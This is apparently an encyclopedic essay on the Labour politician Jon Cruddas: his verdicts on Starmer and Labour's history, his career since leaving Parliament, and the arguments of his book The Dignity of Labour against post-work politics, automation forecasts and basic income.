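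Cruddas uses this scheme to judge leaders, and he judges Starmer harshly on all three counts. *Sir Keir risks risks destroying the Labour Party, Jon Cruddas MP warns*, a Morning Star report, quotes the book's claim that little connects Starmer to the "ethical and spiritual concerns" of Labour's founders. Cruddas adds that Starmer's economics does not seem to rest on any particular theory of inequality, and that he shows no interest in questions of liberty, despite his past as a human rights lawyer. Cruddas had been kinder to earlier leaders. *One Nation* presented Labour's victories under Clement Attlee in 1945, Harold Wilson in the 1960s and Tony Blair in 1997 as cases where the party spoke for national renewal.

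LabourList's reviewer (2024) called the book an intriguing spin on party tradition but thought a pamphlet would have been enough. The reviewer also suspected that readers would care at least as much about Cruddas's view of the present as about his history. The bookseller Schweitzer Online prints warmer endorsements, but one is from the political scientist Mark Wickham-Jones, whom Cruddas thanked in 2014 for helping to organise the One Nation conferences.

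The book's central claim is hard to test, because a historian who knows which governments did well can usually find all three ideas in them. Starmer's record is close to a test. Cruddas judged him lacking on all three, and six months later Starmer won a majority of more than 170 seats. The claim therefore fails if success means winning elections, but it does better if success means governing well and lasting, since Starmer was out of office by July 2026. Cruddas had drawn the same distinction in 2025, when he praised McSweeney to Prospect as an election winner, "as good as you could get", but criticised the operation for not having thought through what governing was for.

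### Since leaving Parliament

Nuffield College, Oxford, where Cruddas had been a visiting fellow, made him an honorary fellow in July 2024, shortly after he left the Commons. In September 2025 he signed the founding statement of Mainstream, a group on Labour's soft left, which sits between the party's socialist left and its right. The other signatories were unusual company for someone so closely associated with Blue Labour. They included Lawson, Clare Short and Jon Lansman, the founder of the pro-Corbyn organisation Momentum (TheyWorkForYou, 2025).

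Mainstream had formed around Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, and the following year its politics conflicted with Blue Labour's. The Independent's *Burnham suffers blow as key Blue Labour figures back Mahmood instead* (2026) reported in May that Glasman wanted the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, as the next leader, amid arguments over Burnham's position on rejoining the European Union. Burnham won a by-election in Makerfield in June, and Lawless (2026), in *Britain poised for ‘Manchesterism’ under presumptive next Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, soon described him as Starmer's presumptive successor. Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July. Cruddas's signature puts him nearer to Burnham's supporters than to Glasman on this occasion, though signing a statement in 2025 did not amount to endorsing a candidate in 2026.

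He also has links with Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank. He launched his 2021 book there, according to Reaction's *The Dignity of Labour interview with Jon…*. In August 2024 the think tank set up a project to develop a politics for Labour in government, and Policy Exchange's *The Future of the Left* credits several of the project's briefings to Rutherford. Cruddas is not on the project's list of authors, so his only clear connection to it is his long partnership with Rutherford.

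In March 2025 Cruddas was writing two books, one about Dagenham and one about Catholics in the Labour Party. Neither seems to have appeared by December 2026. His article on Dagenham for *The Political Quarterly* gives some idea of the first. In it he treats a century of the area's history as a record of how the working class has changed, and proposes using that history to assess the Labour government's performance.

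## The Dignity of Labour and the case against a future without work

### From digital optimism to the Future of Work Commission

While he ran the policy review, Cruddas was enthusiastic about new technology. In *The Politics Of Radical Hope*, a speech he gave at the Royal Society of Arts in July 2014, he said that technology was causing more disruption than at any time since the industrial revolution. People might use cheap digital tools to start businesses, sell to the whole world and design the things they live with, or they might lose secure full-time work and take precarious, badly paid jobs. He said the outcome would depend on politics. Theo Blackwell, a Camden councillor, reviewed the speech for LabourList in *Cruddas’s message is clear* and approved of its "unashamedly futurist stance".

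That November Cruddas gave a second speech, *Jon Cruddas MP's speech about building a digital state* (2014), mostly about government computing. He cited official estimates that moving services online would save £1.7 billion a year. He also said, "It is how we harness technology that matters," and warned that the same technology could produce a more authoritarian society.

In September 2016 Labour's deputy leader, Tom Watson, announced a Future of Work Commission. IBTimes UK's *Will a robot take my job?* listed Cruddas among its members, along with the American philosopher Michael Sandel, whose criticism of meritocracy Cruddas later used in his own book. According to *Labour calls on Whitehall to create cross-departmental ‘Futures Unit’ at DG level* (Rutter, 2017), the commission's December 2017 report found that automation and artificial intelligence would create as many jobs as they destroyed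 if governments adopted the right policies. Information Age's *Labour’s Tom Watson calls on society to “embrace an android”* adds that the commission thought mass technological unemployment "highly unlikely" and recommended a universal retraining scheme. The Future of Work Commission (2017) blamed governments, rather than technology, for falling real wages and insecure work.

Individual commissioners were not responsible for particular findings, so the report is weak evidence of what Cruddas himself expected. He was certainly less satisfied with its remedies. Eight months later, Cruddas (2018) wrote in UnHerd that the usual policy proposals on AI, including retraining people who had lost their jobs to it, were "shockingly weak".

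### The case for a world without work

By then his opponents included post-work writers on his own side, who hold that automation can free people from paid work and that the left should aim for this. Their ideas spread through the Labour left while Jeremy Corbyn led the party. The cover of *Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, called for full automation and a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

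The journalist Aaron Bastani called his version "fully automated luxury communism". A New Statesman feature from about 2021 describes the world such thinkers imagine, with publicly owned driverless cars, solar-powered factories that need no staff, synthetic meat and minerals from asteroids. Goods would be so plentiful that hardly anyone would need to earn a living. Public ownership matters because a private owner of the machines could keep the proceeds.

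Paul Mason, who wrote *PostCapitalism*, made an economic argument in a 2020 issue of *The Political Quarterly* edited by Cruddas and Frederick Harry Pitts, a lecturer at the University of Bristol. *Postcapitalism and the Politics of Work* (Pitts and Cruddas, 2020) lists four ways in which Mason thinks information technology disrupts capitalism. An extra copy of a digital product costs almost nothing to make, which undermines its price. Automation loosens the link between work and wages. Networks become more useful as more people join them, and some parties to a deal know far more than others. Mason wants governments to break up technology monopolies, outlaw business models that only extract rent, give people democratic control of data, and introduce a basic income and free basic services.

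Mason later described the issue as "devoted to attacking" postcapitalism, although it included his own article defending it. Most of the other contributors were critical of the idea. In their introduction, *The Politics of Postcapitalism* (2020), Cruddas and Pitts concluded that the left would be unwise to stake too much on an optimistic view of the future.

### A few pages of Marx

*The Dignity of Labour* followed in 2021. Cruddas thinks post-work politics depends on a misreading of Marx, so he begins his reply by disputing that reading.

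The text is the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858, before *Capital*. Marx imagines industry so advanced that wealth depends less on the hours people work than on scientific knowledge built into machines, which he calls the "general intellect". Italian Marxists took up these pages after watching automation in the Turin car plants in the 1960s and 1970s. Antonio Negri, the best known of them, later argued with Michael Hardt that a "multitude" of people working with knowledge and communication had succeeded the industrial working class. Cruddas recognises this multitude in the young, educated, networked city-dwellers whom Mason sees as the new base of the left.

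The Fragment is used to argue, in three steps, that capitalism will end. First, the value of a car comes from the hours of labour that go into it. Second, robots reduce those hours, so each car contains less value. Third, profit comes out of that value, so as robots spread, profit disappears and capitalism can no longer work. In *Marxism revisited*, Cruddas and Pitts reject the first step. They say it belongs to the economist David Ricardo, and that Marx had discarded it by the time he wrote *Capital*.

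The first step counts the welder's concrete labour, but Cruddas had argued in his thesis that value depends on abstract labour. A car plant can therefore lose most of its welders without bringing capitalism closer to its end, because the price of its cars depends on labour throughout the economy, and the welders may be producing value elsewhere.

This argument works against anyone who generalises from one emptying factory, but it is weaker against someone who expects machines to replace people in most industries at once. People still have to do abstract labour, so there is less of it if they work far fewer hours everywhere. The formula for the rate of profit in Cruddas's thesis supports this, since a firm with no workers has no surplus of its own. The distinction between the two kinds of labour therefore cannot rule out Mason's conclusion, which depends on whether machines are in fact replacing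 people on that scale.

### What a machine does to jobs

Cruddas's second argument, which comes from labour process theory, is that a machine changes a firm's options, but which it chooses depends on the firm, its workers and the law.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers, each of whom makes ten parts in an eight-hour day, so the plant makes 10,000. A new machine doubles output per worker. The firm now has several choices:

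| Choice | Workers | Hours a day | Parts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 1,000 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Halve the staff | 500 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Double the output | 1,000 | 8 | 20,000 |
| Halve the hours | 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 |
| A negotiated mixture | 800 | 6 | 12,000 |

The machine is the same in every row. If the firm halves its staff, it also halves its wage bill. If it halves the hours but keeps daily pay the same, the wage bill doesn't change, the workers take the whole gain as free time, and the firm still has to pay for the machine. No employer would choose that without help. Doubling output works only if the firm can sell twice as many parts. The outcome depends on the market and on the workers' bargaining power, and Cruddas wants politics to concentrate on the latter.

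Thompson (2020), in *Capitalism, Technology and Work*, an article in the Political Quarterly issue, supports him with evidence about employers. The best-known forecast of automation, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, classed 47 per cent of American jobs as vulnerable. Thompson objects that they rated occupations by the skills required, whereas a job is a bundle of tasks tied to a contract, and a machine can take over some of those tasks without ending the job. Hotels and warehouses also run on thin margins and flexible, hard-worked staff, so a robot that could do the work might not be worth buying.

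Thompson thinks firms often use digital technology to direct workers rather than replace them. After Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods, it brought in an inventory system that was supposed to reduce waste. Reports described scorecards, more data entry and much harder work. They also described job cuts, so the system directed workers and replaced some of them.

His article is a strong objection to treating 47 per cent as a prediction. But it cannot show how many jobs are safe, because his argument about cost depends on the price of the machine. A hotel that would never buy a robot to make beds might buy cheap software to handle its bookings.

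### Flat productivity

If machines were rapidly replacing workers while output held up, output per worker would be rising fast. In Britain it has hardly risen since the financial crisis of 2008. Cruddas sees this as evidence of a crisis of bad work, in which firms rely on cheap labour instead of investing. In *The Labour Party and the Future of Work II* (Pitts and Cruddas, 2021), he complains that the usual phrase, "productivity puzzle", sounds almost humorous. He thinks politicians are puzzled because they believed in Thatcher's productivity "miracle", which he had disputed in his thesis.

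Cruddas put the point most bluntly in the left-wing magazine Chartist, after Don Flynn had criticised the book there for judging capitalism by Dagenham. In his reply, *The robots are not coming*, he accepted that he had paid too little attention to global changes in work, but he still called the evidence for automation "highly questionable".

Cruddas has the stronger argument about the years before 2021, and Mason does not mention productivity in his reply to the book. But a post-work writer could accept Cruddas's whole argument. If cheap labour discourages firms from buying machines, they will not automate on their own, which is a reason for the left to demand automation.

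The premise has also lost some of its force. Cruddas's September 2025 talk *From Crisis to Meaning*, part of a series on the common good, still described British wages and productivity as "essentially flat since the financial crisis". By late 2026, however, AI systems could carry out long pieces of programming and other professional work that no machine could have managed when he wrote the book. National productivity responds only after many firms have bought a technology and reorganised their work around it, so flat productivity is good evidence that employers have not yet changed much, but a poor guide to what the machines can do. Strong productivity growth in 2026 would not prove Mason right either, since output per worker can rise without new machinery, as Cruddas's thesis had argued about the 1980s.

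### New Labour and the post-work left

Cruddas argues that Corbyn's young theorists repeated Tony Blair's mistake. In the interview with Pitts and Cruddas, he recalls that people around Blair, some of them former Trotskyists and Communists, believed the knowledge economy would make the industrial working class disappear. They therefore saw little need to rebuild collective bargaining and relied on the Treasury's tax credits to deal with low pay. On his account, the post-work left expects automation to have the same effect and offers a basic income instead. He calls technology a "get-out-of-jail card" for both groups because it lets them avoid the conflict between employers and workers.

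Both policies do give people money without changing who has power at work. Cruddas is still fairly generous about basic income, which he calls "a big powerful idea" with brilliant arguments on both sides. His argument is weaker when he accuses its supporters of technological determinism and of giving up on workers. Prospect's reviewer pointed out that Corbyn's 2019 manifesto promised collective bargaining across whole sectors, and that Bastani, like Cruddas, wants to harness technology for the common good. Phipps, in *There's more to life than work!*, called the book's account of the left "beyond a caricature" and doubted that Cruddas could find a modern Marxist who would shun the unions. A slogan demanding full automation also implies that it might not happen.

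Cruddas's own 2014 speech is awkward for his argument. In it, he said that the new economy's productive force was "the life of the mind", that creative, emotional and intellectual labour produced its raw materials, and that workers' old solidarities had disappeared or become outdated. Most of this is consistent with Negri's views. Cruddas could reply that he had left the outcome to politics, but Bastani can say the same.

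Cruddas made a separate objection in *The humanist left must challenge the rise of cyborg socialism* (2018). Srnicek and Williams had written that "there is no authentic human essence to be realised", and looked forward to cyborg augmentation and synthetic biology. Cruddas linked this to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend the human condition, and called it the new eugenics. Following Francis Fukuyama, he argued that equal rights depend on the belief that all people share a human essence. This is a serious argument against redesigning human beings, but it has little bearing on a shorter working week or a basic income, which people can support without endorsing human augmentation.

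### Dignity and bargaining

The second half of *The Dignity of Labour* is about ethics. Cruddas uses the three ideas of justice he later applied to Labour's history in *A Century of Labour*, and argues that the left has neglected the third, human virtue. Work gives people purpose and standing as well as a wage, so a payment cannot fully replace it. Thompson cites research in which care workers reported strong satisfaction in the work itself but poor pay and hard conditions.

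That makes it doubtful that most people would be glad to lose their jobs, but it does not show that dignity requires a job. Phipps objected that Cruddas roots human worth in labour "and little more". Caring for a parent at home can have as much purpose as doing it for a care company. The geographers Julie MacLeavy and Andrew Lapworth argued in the 2020 issue that any account of the future of work has to include such unpaid labour.

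Cruddas looks for a remedy in the Oxford School, a group of post-war industrial relations scholars that included Allan Flanders and Hugh Clegg. Several had been Communists or Trotskyists before the war, and had learned from the rise of fascism what happens when institutions collapse. Their industrial pluralism was based on the view that employers and workers will always have some conflicting interests. They wanted unions and managers to settle these conflicts through collective bargaining, without either the employer or the state suppressing them. Cruddas sees their influence in the Low Pay Commission, which New Labour set up to advise on the minimum wage.

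His own programme includes stronger employment protection, union recognition, workers on company boards and a constitutional right to work, an idea he takes from Franklin Roosevelt's 1944 State of the Union address. He also supports a job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who cannot find it. He wants firms to take a "high road", in which they compete by investing in skills and equipment and negotiate with their staff over how to use new machines. He argues that people want autonomy and a voice at work, and that both raise productivity. This programme answers Finlayson's objection about power more firmly than *One Nation* did, because a union or a law can oblige an employer to negotiate.

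Britain has little experience by which to judge industrial democracy. British Steel and the Post Office had worker-directors for a time, and the Bullock Committee, which examined the subject in 1977, could not agree. Pitts suggested to Cruddas that such arrangements had usually been found in large manufacturers. Cruddas replied that he had hopes for company law and international labour standards, but that does not explain how bargaining would become established among care workers or delivery riders.

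The Prospect reviewer found the proposals "eerily similar" to those of Corbyn, who had promised elected worker-directors a third of company board seats. The job guarantee, a Green New Deal and a single body to enforce employment law also resembled policies from Corbyn's time. Cruddas would partly agree, since he told Pitts that Labour should keep Corbyn's interest in industrial democracy. Keir Starmer, whose economics Cruddas later dismissed, called the book "an ambitious and essential read".

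### If machines can do the new jobs too

When the plant halves its staff, 500 people need other work. In the past, many would have found it in services or in trades that cheaper parts made possible. The Future of Work Commission's forecast relied on this happening again. If machines can also do the new jobs for less, the firm can double its output without keeping anyone on, and other employers have no reason to hire the 500 either.

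Much of Cruddas's remedy then stops working. A union's bargaining power comes from threatening to withdraw labour that the employer needs, and worker-directors represent a shrinking workforce. The state could still guarantee jobs, but it would have to fund them by taxing whoever owned the machines, which would be close to a basic income that people had to turn up to work to receive. People might also find less dignity in a job that the state had created only to keep them occupied. Cruddas would still be right that technology does not decide who benefits, but that would depend much more on ownership and taxation and much less on what happens at work.

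In his New Statesman reply, *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*, Mason (2021) argues that information technology is already destroying skilled jobs faster than it creates them. Earlier technologies, he says, created a skilled job for the person who operated them, and he contrasts a linotype machine with blogging software, and a manned strike aircraft with a drone. He denies that automation will soon replace low-paid jobs or make unions pointless, and says there is "every reason to fight" for decent work. He expects good jobs to survive, but "there will not be enough of them". Mason adds that owners now also profit from debt and personal data, so a politics concerned only with wages misses much of how they make their money.

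His examples are less clear-cut than he suggests, since drones have crews and software companies employ programmers. He also gives no figures for jobs lost and gained. His forecast is more plausible now than it was in 2021, because AI can do some of the programming too.

Cruddas and Pitts's strongest reply concerns power. Pitts told the New Statesman that new workplace technology had tended in the past to go together with strong unions and struggles for higher pay, and that this strength had eroded. People whose labour nobody needs could still vote for a basic income, but they could not strike to win one. If that is the future, workers would do better to secure a share of the income from the machines while employers still depend on them, which gives both men a reason to want stronger unions now.

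Cruddas also doubted in 2018 that the state could afford a basic income, because mass unemployment would reduce the tax revenue that pays for it. He dismissed a robot tax, arguing that nobody could define a robot. But a government could tax company profits without defining a robot, and his job guarantee would need the same revenue.

### Cruddas on artificial intelligence

The UnHerd article is his fullest treatment of AI. He quoted estimates that AI and related technologies could replace between 22 and 40 per cent of British jobs within two decades, and was less sceptical of such estimates than he was three years later. He also worried about political campaigns that exploit personal data and advertisers who read people's faces. He wrote that politicians could not assess what developers told them and so were easily swayed by apocalyptic or utopian stories. He wanted them to decide first what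 value they put on work, privacy and freedom.

Cruddas thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom had a conflict of interest as both a transhumanist and the head of an Oxford institute that advised government. Cruddas misnamed the institute, which was called the Future of Humanity Institute. He does not appear to have published anything on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend.

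In *The Labour Party and the Future of Work III* (Pitts and Cruddas, 2021), Cruddas described *The Dignity of Labour* as the first of three books, the last of which would defend human rights against transhumanism and new technology. The third book has not appeared, but he returned to the subject in his 2025 talk. He was encouraged that the new Pope had chosen the name Leo, after Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on the condition of labour. He also named "a workless future" and transhumanism among the big issues of the time. It is unclear whether he now thought such a future likely or was still naming an idea that he wanted the left to resist.
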